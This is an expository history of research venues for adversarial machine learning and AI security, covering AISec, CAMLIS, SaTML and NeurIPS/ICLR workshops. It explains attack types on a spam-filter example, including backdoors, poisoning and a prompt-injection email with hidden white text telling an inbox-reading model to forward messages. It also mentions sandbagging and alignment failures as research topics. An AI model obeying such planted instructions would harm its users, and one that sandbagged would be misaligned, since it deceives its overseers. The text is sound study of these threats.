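# Academic venues for adversarial machine learning and the security of machine learning systems

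## Two research communities and the venues they share

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learning systems and of defences against them. A learning system, such as a spam filter, a malware detector or a chatbot, is any program whose behaviour comes from data rather than from hand-written rules. Researchers in both computer security and machine learning work on the subject. Security researchers start by assuming that there is an opponent. Machine learning researchers have mostly started by assuming that the data a system receives in use will resemble the data it learned from, which no longer holds when someone is trying to fool the system.

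The two groups publish in different places and judge papers by different standards, but since 2007 they have met at a small set of workshops and conferences. That year NeurIPS (then called NIPS), one of the main machine learning conferences, hosted a workshop on learning in adversarial environments. According to NeurIPS's *Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments for Computer Security*, one of the workshop's purposes was to "initiate a dialog between computer security and machine learning researchers". Fifteen years later, Papernot (2022) announced a new conference in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* and said it should help develop a "unified, coherent scientific community", which suggests that such a community did not yet exist.

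### Attacks on a spam filter

In its simplest version, an email provider's spam filter has a weight for every word, learned from messages that users have marked as spam or not spam. It adds up the weights of the words in a new message and sends the message to the junk folder if the total is above zero. If "prize" has a weight of +3, "claim" +2 and "agenda" −1.5, a message with the first two words scores 5 and is sent to junk. A spammer who adds "agenda" and three other words of the same weight lowers the score to −1, and the message reaches the inbox with its offer unchanged.

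This is evasion, an attack on a trained model through its inputs. The doctored message is an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. As early as January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed at the MIT Spam Conference that a spammer could automate evasion by using one learning filter to find words that would get a message past another.

Spam filters also keep learning from the mail users report. A spammer can open a few thousand accounts, send spam to them and mark it all as legitimate, so the next version of the filter gives less weight to spam words. Attacking a model through the data it learns from is called poisoning. Poisoning can also cause a filter to block a company's real mail, if the attacker sends spam stuffed with the company's product names.

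A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and activates with a chosen trigger. For example, the filter might let through every message containing a particular string of characters but work normally on everything else, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a given record was in a model's training data. Someone with a copy of a private email could submit it to the filter and check how confident the verdict is, since models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on.

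If the filter is replaced with a language model that reads the inbox and acts on it, the spammer can try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that a language model will read so that the model follows them. For example, the spammer could send an email with an instruction to forward the last ten messages, written in white text on a white background.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

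Whether any of these attacks matters depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible to refute or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could, for example, rewrite the model's weights.

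An attacker often wants the model to make a specific kind of error. For example, a malware author wants the detector to classify a malicious program as harmless, and has no interest in making it flag harmless programs.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, which means full knowledge of the model and its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker does not know the model but may be able to query it and perhaps see its probabilities as well as its decisions. Security researchers traditionally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. The defender may keep a small secret, much like an encryption key, but Carlini and colleagues say it should be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to recover by querying the system. A spam filter's word weights make a poor secret because a spammer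 can estimate them by sending enough test messages.

Capability is the hardest to pin down. For images, researchers commonly set a limit on distance. If $x$ is the original input, $x'$ the altered one and $D$ a measure of the difference between them, the attacker must keep $D(x,x') \leq \epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ measure this means that no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$. One can then define how badly a model $f$ does in the worst case:

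$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\leq\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. For each input, the attacker picks the $x'$ within the limit that makes $L$ largest, and the formula averages these values of $L$ over all inputs.

Researchers usually cannot compute the maximum exactly, so they run an attack and report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried within the threat model. This figure is only an upper limit on accuracy under the worst possible attack, because a stronger one may exist. For example, if a filter judges 950 of 1,000 messages correctly and an attack that may add ten words flips 600 of those, robust accuracy is 35%. If someone later finds a better way to choose the ten words and flips 900, robust accuracy falls to 5%, although the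 filter has not changed.

The distance limit doesn't fit malware at all, since an attacker may change a program as much as he likes provided it still does its harm. Carlini and colleagues concede that distance limits match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks. That seems fair, but withstanding small changes doesn't show that a model is safe from a spammer.

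### AI for security and security of AI

AI for security uses machine learning to do security work, such as filtering spam. Security of AI protects machine learning systems themselves from attack, for example by keeping spammers from gaming the filter. The two fields share fewer skills than one might expect from their names. A person can work for years on either detecting malware in network logs or breaking image classifiers without ever doing the other.

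Most of the venues accept both research that applies AI to security and research on the security of AI. The ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security (AISec) meets alongside the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS). Its first proceedings, listed in the dblp bibliography's *1st AISecCCS 2008*, include a paper on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that tell people from bots, and a position paper on open problems in the security of learning. The programme in AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026) has 15 papers on AI for security and privacy in the morning and 24 on the security and privacy of AI in the afternoon.

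The practitioners' Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) has a similar mixture. Its 2025 proceedings, PMLR's *Conference on Applied Machine Learning for Information Security*, include both a paper on keeping malware classifiers current and one on planting backdoors in language models. The Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), run by the engineering society IEEE, is the exception. The topics listed in *3rd IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* include attacks on machine learning, defences, privacy and fairness, but not spam or intrusion detection.

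Some work belongs to both sides of the division. AISec gave its 2026 award for AI for security to Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, who use prompt injection as a defence against hacking agents that run on language models. The division still matters for any count of "AI security researchers", because the total can change a good deal depending on which half of the programme one counts.

### How a paper gets in

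Organisers of a computer science venue publish a call for papers, with topics, rules and a deadline, and invite a programme committee of researchers to review the submissions. AISec's 2026 committee has well over a hundred members, from universities and companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Review is usually double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers do not learn each other's identities. The NeurIPS 2026 handbook treats doctoral advisers, their students and anyone who has co-authored a research article with the author in the last three years as having a conflict of interest. In a small specialty, this can exclude many of the people who know the topic best from reviewing a paper.

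Submissions to SaTML 2025 were due on 27 September 2024. If another conference had rejected a paper, its authors had to attach the earlier reviews and explain what they had changed. Each paper got two reviews, and by the end of October the chairs had rejected those with no realistic chance of acceptance. For the rest, authors and reviewers exchanged anonymous messages for two weeks, and authors could revise their papers during that time. Decisions came on 12 December, eleven weeks after the deadline. A few papers could get a "major revision", in which the same reviewers assess a revised version, much as they would at a journal.

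Accepted papers at IEEE SaTML go into formal proceedings. This makes the venue archival, meaning that authors cannot publish the same paper again elsewhere. They can present a paper at a non-archival workshop and later submit an improved version to a conference. Reviewers at such workshops expect less. Under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, ideas in workshop submissions may be "only partially supported or in progress", and the workshop on trustworthy machine learning at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) asked for no more than four pages of text, according to RTML's *Call for Papers*. Some workshops are archival, however, including AISec, which archives every paper type it accepts.

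In computer science, the main form of publication is usually the conference paper, not the journal article as in most sciences. Committees review each paper in full, the leading conferences reject most submissions, and hiring and promotion panels judge candidates by their accepted conference papers much as panels in biology judge them by their journal articles. The usual explanation is that machine learning results become outdated quickly, and an eleven-week review is fast by journal standards. As a result, a committee of a few dozen to a few hundred volunteers, most of whom publish in the same field, decides which work enters the published record.

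### What reviewers ask

If a paper presented a new spam filter that stops 95% of doctored messages, a security reviewer would ask who doctored the messages and whether they knew how the filter worked. A machine learning reviewer would ask what is new in the method and how the previous best filter scored on the same messages.

That description is exaggerated, but the written rules partly support it. The ACM CCS 2026 *Call for Papers* invites work on "all real-world aspects of computer security and privacy" and requires theoretical papers to argue convincingly that they are relevant to practice. Any committee member may have to review any paper, so authors must write for a general security researcher. NeurIPS, by contrast, allows theoretical papers without experiments and asks reviewers to judge their assumptions against the norms of the existing literature. Under those rules, reviewers could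 accept an assumption about attackers that no real attacker meets, if enough earlier papers had made it.

Reviewers at NeurIPS judge quality, clarity, significance and originality. Under significance they consider whether a paper addresses a difficult task "in a better way than previous work", and in practice "better" often means a higher score on a shared benchmark, a fixed dataset on which everybody tests. Under the guidelines, originality does not require an entirely new method, and new insight from evaluating existing methods is "equally valuable". None of the general criteria mentions an attacker. The ethics code in the NeurIPS handbook does cover security, but in terms of the harm a paper might do, and authors who expose a vulnerability should follow responsible disclosure procedures.

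Security reviewers have good reason for their questions. A few hundred or a few thousand random inputs are enough to estimate average accuracy. But robustness is a claim that *no* permitted attack succeeds, and random testing is nearly useless for checking it because it rarely finds the failures an attacker would search for deliberately. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion tries, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

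A ready-made attack cannot serve as the shared benchmark either. Many attacks use the model's gradient to find the small change to the input that does the most damage. Some defences hide the gradient, so the attack fails and the model looks robust when it is not. This is called gradient masking. Researchers therefore demand adaptive attacks, which a tester designs after the defence is final and with full knowledge of how it works.

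Machine learning researchers reasonably reply that not all work on robustness is about attackers. A researcher may want to know how a system behaves in the worst case, or use adversarial examples to measure how differently people and machines see. Carlini and colleagues accept both motives, though they still want everyone to state a threat model and test against adaptive attacks. They are more critical of security scenarios that authors repeat out of habit. Their example is an attacker who alters road signs to confuse self-driving cars but may in practice have little money to gain from it.

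### The venues

NeurIPS, ICLR and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) host workshops whose names and organisers change from year to year. The other venues are more stable. The earliest talks CAMLIS lists are from its 2017 conference (CAMLIS, *2017 Presentations*), and it had proceedings by its 2021 edition (CEUR-WS, *Proceedings of the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security*, 2022). SaTML had IEEE proceedings from its first meeting, in Raleigh, North Carolina (dblp, *SaTML 2023*).

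| Venue | First year | Host | Archival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML | 2007 (at NeurIPS) | The machine learning conference concerned | Usually not |
| AISec | 2008 | ACM CCS | Yes |
| CAMLIS | 2017 | Its own organisers | Optional; proceedings by 2021 |
| SaTML | 2023 | IEEE | Yes |

Accepted papers, committee seats and invited talks identify someone as an AI security researcher, since no venue confers the title. Nicolas Papernot has all three. He co-wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* with eight others, gave a keynote at AISec in 2018 (ACM SIGSAC, *AISec Proceedings*, 2018), and then co-chaired the first SaTML committee. IEEE also lists him as a programme chair of its 2027 Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference that has run since 1980.

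An engineer who defends a company's models might give a talk at CAMLIS Red instead of publishing a paper. CAMLIS wanted "concrete, field-tested implementations" for this one-day workshop and published no proceedings, so a count of papers will miss that engineer. This raises the questions of who came to be considered an AI security researcher, by whose standards, and whether the answer changed once the systems under attack were language models.

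## The record of the ACM AISec workshop, 2008 to 2026

AISec has met and published proceedings every year since 2008, the longest unbroken record of any venue in the field. Its calls, programmes and proceedings show whom the organisers invited and which papers the committee accepted. ACM's figures for eleven of the eighteen meetings up to 2025 also show how many papers the committee rejected.

### The first meetings

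Richard Lippmann of MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Pavel Laskov of the Fraunhofer institute FIRST in Berlin organised the 2007 NIPS workshop and later edited a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* on the same subject. Laskov also co-wrote a paper for the first AISec, and AISec's *18th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2025) still lists him as a reviewer.

The first AISec took place in Alexandria, Virginia, on 27 October 2008, ten months after the NIPS workshop. The committee accepted nine of 20 submissions, according to the table of older figures in ACM's *AISec '24* (2024). Going by the contents listed in dblp, seven were research papers and two were position papers, which argue for a view or a research agenda instead of reporting a result.

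Most of the nine papers applied AI to security. One team used data compression to detect malware, another mined data on worms to write their signatures automatically, and Laskov and his co-authors studied how to choose features for anomaly detection. A paper on reputation systems that resist manipulation came closer to the security of AI. Only one, a position paper from the University of California, Berkeley, was directly about attacks on machine learning.

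The 2009 chairs wrote in ACM's *AISec '09* (2009) that the workshop's mission was to stimulate more collaboration between the security and AI communities. They accepted ten of 24 submissions and placed seven of those in sessions for position papers, which suggests that people were still arguing about what to study. One of the seven proposed a framework for measuring the security of a learning system, in which an evaluator formally describes the deployed model and the attacker's constraints, then computes the best attack that satisfies them. Researchers who report robust accuracy today follow much the same steps.

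### Limits on what an attacker can do

The Berkeley paper, *Open Problems in the Security of Learning* (2008), by Marco Barreno and seven colleagues, proposed three directions for research. The first was to bound an attacker's influence. It is easy to show that someone who controls some of the training data can do harm, but Barreno and colleagues wanted to know the most harm that a given amount of control allows.

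A simple case shows why such a bound can exist. Suppose an email provider treats an account as suspicious if it sends far more than the average number of messages. Of 100 accounts, 99 send 10 messages a day, and the attacker uses the last one to send 10,000. The mean is now

$$\frac{99\times 10+10{,}000}{100}\approx 110,$$

so another spammer who sends 100 messages a day looks normal. The median is still 10. To move it, the attacker would need about half of the accounts. A provider that uses the median can therefore say how many accounts an attacker must control before the threshold becomes meaningless, whereas with the mean a single account is enough. Statisticians had studied estimates of this kind for decades under the name of robust statistics, a topic that AISec's organisers still list in their call for 2026.

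Barreno and colleagues also asked which of an attacker's abilities help him most. Adding messages to a spam filter's training data might help a spammer more than knowing the filter's word weights, or less, and a defender with a limited budget would want to know which to prevent. Their last research direction was designing learning methods that account for an opponent from the start.

A machine learning reviewer would have recognised little of this as a result. AISec's position papers let authors publish a research agenda in archival proceedings, and several of those authors later worked through theirs at the same workshop.

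### A taxonomy worked on the spam filter

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), by Ling Huang, Anthony Joseph and three colleagues, grew out of an invited talk at AISec in 2010 and helped give the field its present name. Four of the five had also written the Berkeley position paper. One of those four, Benjamin Rubinstein, was an editor of the 2011 proceedings in which the paper appeared, according to dblp's *Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec)*.

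Huang and colleagues sorted attacks by three properties. The first is the attacker's influence. In a causative attack he changes the training data, which most researchers now call poisoning. In an exploratory attack he leaves the training alone and works on the finished model, for instance through evasion. The second property is the kind of damage. An attack on integrity gets bad input past the system, an attack on availability causes so many errors or delays that the system becomes useless, and an attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the users. Applied to the spam filter, these two properties give six cases:

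| Damage | Causative (through training data) | Exploratory (on the trained filter) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Mark spam as legitimate so that the next version lets it in | Add innocent words to a spam message |
| Availability | Fill spam with ordinary words so that the filter blocks real mail | Send attachments that take the filter very long to process |
| Privacy | Plant messages that make later verdicts reveal more about other users' mail | Submit a copy of a private email and see how confident the verdict is |

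The third property is how specific the attack is. In 2008, Blaine Nelson and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the taxonomy, illustrated it with attacks on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. They sent the filter spam that contained a whole dictionary of ordinary words. After training on these messages, the filter treated the same words in real mail as signs of spam. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. This attack is indiscriminate because it affects all mail. In the targeted version, the spammer uses only words he expects in one particular message, such as a rival's bid for a contract, so that the victim never sees it.

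The taxonomy is useful because different attacks need different defences. Removing suspicious messages from a provider's training data may stop the dictionary attack, but it won't stop a spammer who chooses words that get past the filter. Huang and colleagues also put privacy in the same scheme as evasion and poisoning. That grouping seems to have lasted, and AISec's sessions have since mixed research on evading malware detectors with proofs about data privacy.

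### Dagstuhl and the call of 2014

In September 2012 Joseph and Doug Tygar, both from the Berkeley group, organised a week-long meeting on machine learning for computer security with Laskov and with Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari. It took place at Schloss Dagstuhl, a venue in western Germany for invitation-only computer science meetings. Researchers from both fields discussed how to make machine learning secure and how to use it in security products. AISec's organisers later cited this meeting and the next month's AISec workshop as signs of rising interest in the subject.

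Some of the groups at Dagstuhl regularly supplied editors for AISec's proceedings. Nelson, who worked on the Dagstuhl report, co-edited them in 2013, and Rubinstein did in 2014. For every year from 2017 to 2024 except 2020, dblp lists an editor from Roli's university, first Battista Biggio, then Ambra Demontis, then Maura Pintor. Laskov was still organising at Dagstuhl in 2025, when he, Günnemann and two others edited the seminar report *Security and Privacy of Large Language Models*. The chairs of a workshop the size of AISec write the call for papers and recruit the reviewers, and for long stretches they came from a few connected laboratories, though an editor's name on the proceedings doesn't show how much influence that person had over the selection.

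In *7th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2014), AISec's organisers wrote that security researchers often treated learning components as "black-box solvers", while learning researchers seldom thought about security or privacy when designing algorithms. Seven years of workshops had evidently not fixed this. The organisers called the area where the two communities met "secure learning" and AISec its "sole long-running venue". That praise deserves a little scepticism, because a call for papers is also an advertisement.

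The 2014 organisers particularly wanted papers on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the output of a computation hardly depends on any one person's record. The topic was popular among theorists and database researchers at the time. The organisers connected it with AI and learning, and their description of it did not require an attacker who sends malicious inputs. The workshop's idea of security was already broad enough to include researchers who had never worked on malware.

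### Submissions and acceptances

The older figures come from ACM, which published those for 2009 with that year's proceedings. For later years, the number of accepted papers comes from AISec's own pages.

| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 2009 | 24 | 10 | 42% |
| 2010 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 2012 | 24 | 10 | 42% |
| 2013 | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| 2014 | 24 | 12 | 50% |
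| 2015 | 25 | 11 | 44% |
| 2016 | 38 | 12 | 32% |
| 2017 | 36 | 11 | 31% |
| 2018 | 32 | 9 | 28% |
| 2023 | – | 21 | – |
| 2024 | 72 | 18 | 25% |
| 2025 | – | 24 | – |
| 2026 | – | 39 | – |

Up to 2015, the committee accepted about half of the papers it received. With only 15 to 25 submissions a year, it could not have shaped the field much by rejecting papers, and its influence came from whom it invited and who chose to submit. The acceptance rate then fell because submissions increased while the number of accepted papers stayed between nine and twelve until 2018. The workshop probably could not fit more talks into its single day. The committee accepted 39 papers for 2026, which would imply about 156 submissions at the 2024 acceptance rate, but that rate may well have changed.

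Submissions to AISec fell from 38 in 2016 to 36 in 2017 and 32 in 2018, even though adversarial examples against neural networks had become a busy topic in machine learning. Many of the new researchers must have sent their work elsewhere, most likely to the machine learning conferences where they already published.

The 2018 programme, in ACM's *AISec '18* (2018), fits that reading. Six of the nine papers were in sessions on AI for finding software flaws, detecting attacks or forensics, and only three were in the session on adversarial machine learning. Those three show what a security workshop could add. In one of them, Gröndahl and colleagues rebuilt seven published hate speech detectors and fooled all of them with typos, shifted word boundaries or innocuous extra words, a method spammers had long used. A combination of these changes also fooled Perspective, Google's commercial detector.

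Du and colleagues dropped the usual rule that an adversarial example must resemble an original image, because an attacker often doesn't care what the image looks like. They started from a plain grey picture and could make an image classifier give any answer they chose after an average of 1,701 queries. Hashemi and colleagues attacked defences that hide the gradient, and needed little or no knowledge of how those defences worked. Each team relaxed an assumption about the attacker that others had made for convenience. The year before, AISec had published Carlini and Wagner's much-cited attack on ten detectors of adversarial examples, so weak papers can't be the reason the workshop stayed small.

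### Indirect prompt injection

*Not What You've Signed Up For*, by Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi and four colleagues, won the best paper award in 2023, according to AISec's *16th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2023). Greshake and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can put instructions for the model in a web page or an email, without ever talking to it directly. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Before then, most people had thought of prompt injection as something a user types into a chatbot.

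The attack works because a language model receives its user's request and the material it is meant to process as one stream of text. Ordinary software has a similar weakness when it treats a visitor's input as a command, and security researchers have worked on that problem for decades. A reader trained in security could follow the idea without knowing about gradients. This security focus fits the authors' employers, which were Saarland University, a small security company and CISPA, a German research centre for information security.

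The paper was the only one of the year's 21 accepted papers with a language model in its title. The organisers gave it one of four spotlight talks, and Mario Fritz, one of its authors, spoke about the same threats in a keynote that afternoon. Judging by their titles, four of the 18 papers at the 17th workshop, in 2024, involved language models, as did ten of 24 in 2025, three of which had "prompt injection" in their titles. These counts are rough, since a title can leave out the model an author used, but the increase is too large for that to matter.

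Some of the researchers who wrote the new papers had been in the field for years. Carlini and Wagner, with three co-authors, published a defence against prompt injection at AISec in 2025. Dario Pasquini had a spotlight talk in 2024 on learning the trigger strings for prompt injection automatically instead of writing them by hand, and he co-wrote the 2026 award paper that uses prompt injection against hacking agents. Florian Tramèr, who co-edited the proceedings in 2022 and 2023, co-wrote a runner-up in 2026. These examples cover too few researchers to settle whether newcomers replaced the older ones, but they are evidence against a complete turnover.

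Lea Schönherr of CISPA told the AISec audience in 2024 that established methods from adversarial machine learning do not transfer easily to generative models. For the 2026 meeting, which takes place in The Hague in November, the organisers chose a keynote by Boris Köpf of Microsoft on information-flow control, which security researchers have studied since the 1970s. A system using this approach labels data and enforces fixed rules about where the data may go and what it may influence. For example, an email assistant could read a stranger's message, but that message could not cause it to forward other mail. According to Köpf's abstract on AISec's page, most current defences offer no strong assurance or depend on a person to approve each important action. If he is right, language models have made specialists in operating systems or programming languages more useful to AI security than they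 were when the targets were image classifiers.

### The calls of 2025 and 2026

The calls for 2024 and 2025 are nearly identical. In both, the organisers invited work on the misuse of language models and on "safety and ethical issues of Generative AI", so safety was already a topic before 2026. For 2025 they added a line on securing AI agents and dropped one on methods for generating training and test data.

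They changed much more for 2026. The number of topics under each heading went as follows:

| Heading in the call | AISec 2025 | AISec 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 6 | 5 |
| Security applications | 11 | 8 |
| Security-related AI problems | 12 | 12 |
| AI safety and trustworthiness | none | 10 |
| Total | 29 | 35 |

Under theory, the organisers renamed "adversarial learning" to "Adversarial ML", broadened "security of deep learning systems" to cover AI and machine learning systems in general, and removed learning in games. Under applications, they merged spam with phishing and removed botnets, social networks, big data, user authentication and the line on agents, which had been added a year earlier. They added web security, data markets and extracting cyber threat intelligence. Under the third heading, they added human factors and usable AI and removed anomaly detection.

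The single line on the safety of generative AI grew into a block of ten. The block covers alignment failures, in which a model pursues something other than what its developers intended, and scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check. It lists dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help with something like a cyberattack or a weapon, and sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could. The block also includes guardrails and containment for autonomous agents, which moves agents from an application of security to a safety problem.

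Several of these topics don't fit the threat models that AISec papers had used since 2008. In all six cells of the spam filter taxonomy, the attacker is a person outside the system. With sandbagging or an alignment failure, the threat comes from the model itself, and there may be no outside attacker. Researchers who study such behaviour might never have called it security, but since 2026 the workshop has explicitly invited their work, under a heading that lists more topics than the one for spam, malware and intrusion detection.

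The 2026 programme gives each half of the field four spotlight talks and one distinguished paper award. In earlier years the reviewers chose a single best paper from all submissions, but in 2026 the workshop chairs and the steering committee chose the winners from the spotlight papers. An author working on malware detection therefore no longer competes with the more fashionable half for the prize. All four winners and runners-up, across both halves, deal with language models or agents.

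### Benchmarks and the use of AI tools

For years AISec took three types of paper: original research, position and open-problem papers, and systematization of knowledge papers, which organise and test existing work. In 2026 the organisers added benchmark papers. The committee rejects any benchmark paper submitted without a working link to the benchmark. For the other types, sharing code or data is encouraged but not required.

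The practice of sharing benchmarks comes from machine learning. It has a weakness in security, because a fixed set of attacks becomes easier to pass once defenders have seen it. One runner-up, *Trojan Hippo Bench*, describes its benchmark of attacks on agents' memory as "dynamic", which suggests that it was designed with this problem in mind. The other runner-up, *ScopeBench*, from the company Dreadnode, tests whether agents under pressure to reach a goal attack only the targets they are allowed to. A firm that runs such agents may have a benchmark to offer long before it has a theorem or a new attack, and the new paper type gives its engineers a way to publish in the proceedings.

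The 2026 call for papers added a section on generative AI, which the 2025 call did not have. Every submission must include a paragraph stating whether and how far the authors used generative AI, even if they used none. Authors may use it to write code, generate data or help with the text, within ACM's general policies. Reviewers must also declare their use, and the organisers warn them that sharing part of a submission with some tools may break confidentiality. Disclosure depends on honesty, and a reviewer with several papers to finish by a deadline has a reason not to disclose. The time allowed for reviewing, from the final submission deadline to the notification of authors, grew from 30 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025 and 47 in 2026.

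### Invitations and accepted papers

The ten lines on AI safety in the 2026 call for papers are good evidence that the chairs considered the subject part of AISec, or were at least willing to read papers on it. The call doesn't show whether anyone submitted a paper on scalable oversight, or whether the reviewers would have known how to judge one.

The topics in AISec's call for papers may be a poor guide to what the workshop publishes, as CAPTCHAs show. The first AISec had a paper on them, and in 2009 researchers argued in another paper that the CAPTCHA of the time might be near the end of its useful life. In 2018 Zhao and colleagues broke ten popular image CAPTCHAs. The organisers still invited papers on the "design and analysis of CAPTCHAs" in 2026, although none of the 63 papers accepted from 2023 to 2025 has the word in its title. Organisers tend to start from last year's call, so an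 old topic can stay on the list because nobody deletes it.

CAPTCHA papers may be missing because researchers lost interest, sent their work to other conferences or had it rejected by AISec's reviewers. The published record doesn't show which explanation is right. In 2024 the committee rejected 54 papers, three times as many as it accepted, and neither their titles nor their reviews are public. Researchers who never submitted are even harder to trace. Someone who broke image classifiers in 2018 and sent the paper straight to a machine learning conference does not appear in AISec's files.

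## The record of robustness workshops at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML

Machine learning researchers began studying the subject seriously after two ICLR papers, in 2014 and 2015, on adversarial examples in neural networks. Neither paper cites any work from computer security, although researchers had been attacking spam filters for ten years and AISec had met since 2008. From 2017, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML hosted workshops on attacks nearly every year, and the emphasis on attackers in the calls for papers gradually declined.

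### Blind spots in neural networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to know what such networks actually learn. They took an image $x$ that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce a wrong label $l$ of their choosing:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

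Here $f$ gives the network's label and $m$ is the number of pixel values, each of which must stay between 0 and 1. The problem is too hard to solve exactly, but an approximate search succeeded on every image tested. After changes that people could hardly see, the image classifier AlexNet labelled a set of different pictures as ostriches. On handwritten digits, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced the accuracy of simple networks to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits almost unreadable, but accuracy was still 51%.

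The altered images also fooled other networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data, altered images to fool one of them, and enlarged the changes to 0.1 per pixel. The other network then misclassified 43% of these images, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. A security researcher would conclude that attackers can practise on their own models, but Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the networks have "intrinsic blind spots" and suggested adding such images to the training data to improve accuracy.

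In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, such as a spam filter that adds up word weights, and not because they are too irregular, which was the obvious guess. Suppose a linear model scores an image with $n$ pixel values, using weights of average size $m$. Shifting every value by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score will raise it by $\epsilon m n$. With $\epsilon=0.007$, $m=0.01$ and $n=100{,}000$, the score rises by 7, though no single value has changed visibly. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and would typically move the score by about 0.02.

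A neural network has no single list of weights, so they used the gradient of the error $L$ instead:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

Adding $\eta$ to the image moves each pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the error. This fast gradient sign method takes one backward pass through the network instead of a long search. With $\epsilon=0.25$, it fooled one type of digit classifier on 89.4% of test images. Training such a network on both ordinary and altered digits reduced that figure to 17.9%, and also reduced the error on ordinary digits from 1.14% to about 0.78%. The abstract mentions only the improvement on ordinary digits, which is what a machine learning reviewer would have looked for.

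Goodfellow and colleagues based the limit on the attacker on the precision of digital images, which often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard differences below 1/255 of the range. They reasoned that no sensible classifier should react to changes smaller than that. For digits they used a limit of 0.25, about 64 times as large, and argued that people can still read the altered digits. They did not ask what an attacker might want or be able to do in either case, and later critics of small-perturbation research objected to this.

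The linearity explanation is in some doubt. If it were right, an image and its altered copy should usually lie in the same region, within which the network is exactly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The attack works regardless, and a newcomer with a standard set of images could run it without any experience of malware. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing the phenomenon, which is fair for imperceptible changes to images, but evasion is much older.

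### The workshops from 2017 to 2024

In December 2017, ten years after its workshop on adversarial environments, NIPS hosted a workshop on machine learning and computer security. That year it also ran a contest between attacks and defences on images. NeurIPS's *Machine Learning and Computer Security* lists six organisers for the workshop, including Nicolas Papernot, Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song. Seven of the 13 reviewers came from Berkeley, where much of AISec's early work on attacks also began.

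A year later Papernot chaired a successor, Security in Machine Learning. Its NeurIPS page (2018) lists 27 new papers and three that had already appeared elsewhere. The new ones included a public dataset for training malware detectors and a method for guessing passwords, so the workshop still covered AI for security. Two teams, one at MIT and one mostly at Saarland University, had examined the same defence, adversarial logit pairing, and presented their results on the same day.

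| Workshop | Host | Organisers | Had organised an earlier one in this table | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning and Computer Security | NIPS 2017 | 6 | – | – |
| Security in Machine Learning | NeurIPS 2018 | 5 | 2 | 30 |
| Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems | ICLR 2021 | 7 | 2 | 50 |
| AdvML-Frontiers | ICML 2022 | 7 | 0 | 53 |
| AdvML-Frontiers | ICML 2023 | – | – | 88 |
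| AdvML-Frontiers | NeurIPS 2024 | 10 | at least 6 | about 30 |

Of these workshops, AdvML-Frontiers (New Frontiers in Adversarial Machine Learning) comes closest to a permanent institution. The series moved from ICML to NeurIPS, but Sijia Liu, Pin-Yu Chen, Kathrin Grosse and three others organised both the first and the third meeting.

In 2019, ICLR held its first workshops on set topics, including Safe ML, which drew about 100 people and covered both near-term and long-term safety. Krakovna helped organise it to bring researchers in the two areas together. Of the 35 accepted papers, 14 were on adversarial examples and five were on long-term safety (Krakovna, 2019, *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*). The programme leaned towards adversarial examples because half of the near-term submissions were about them.

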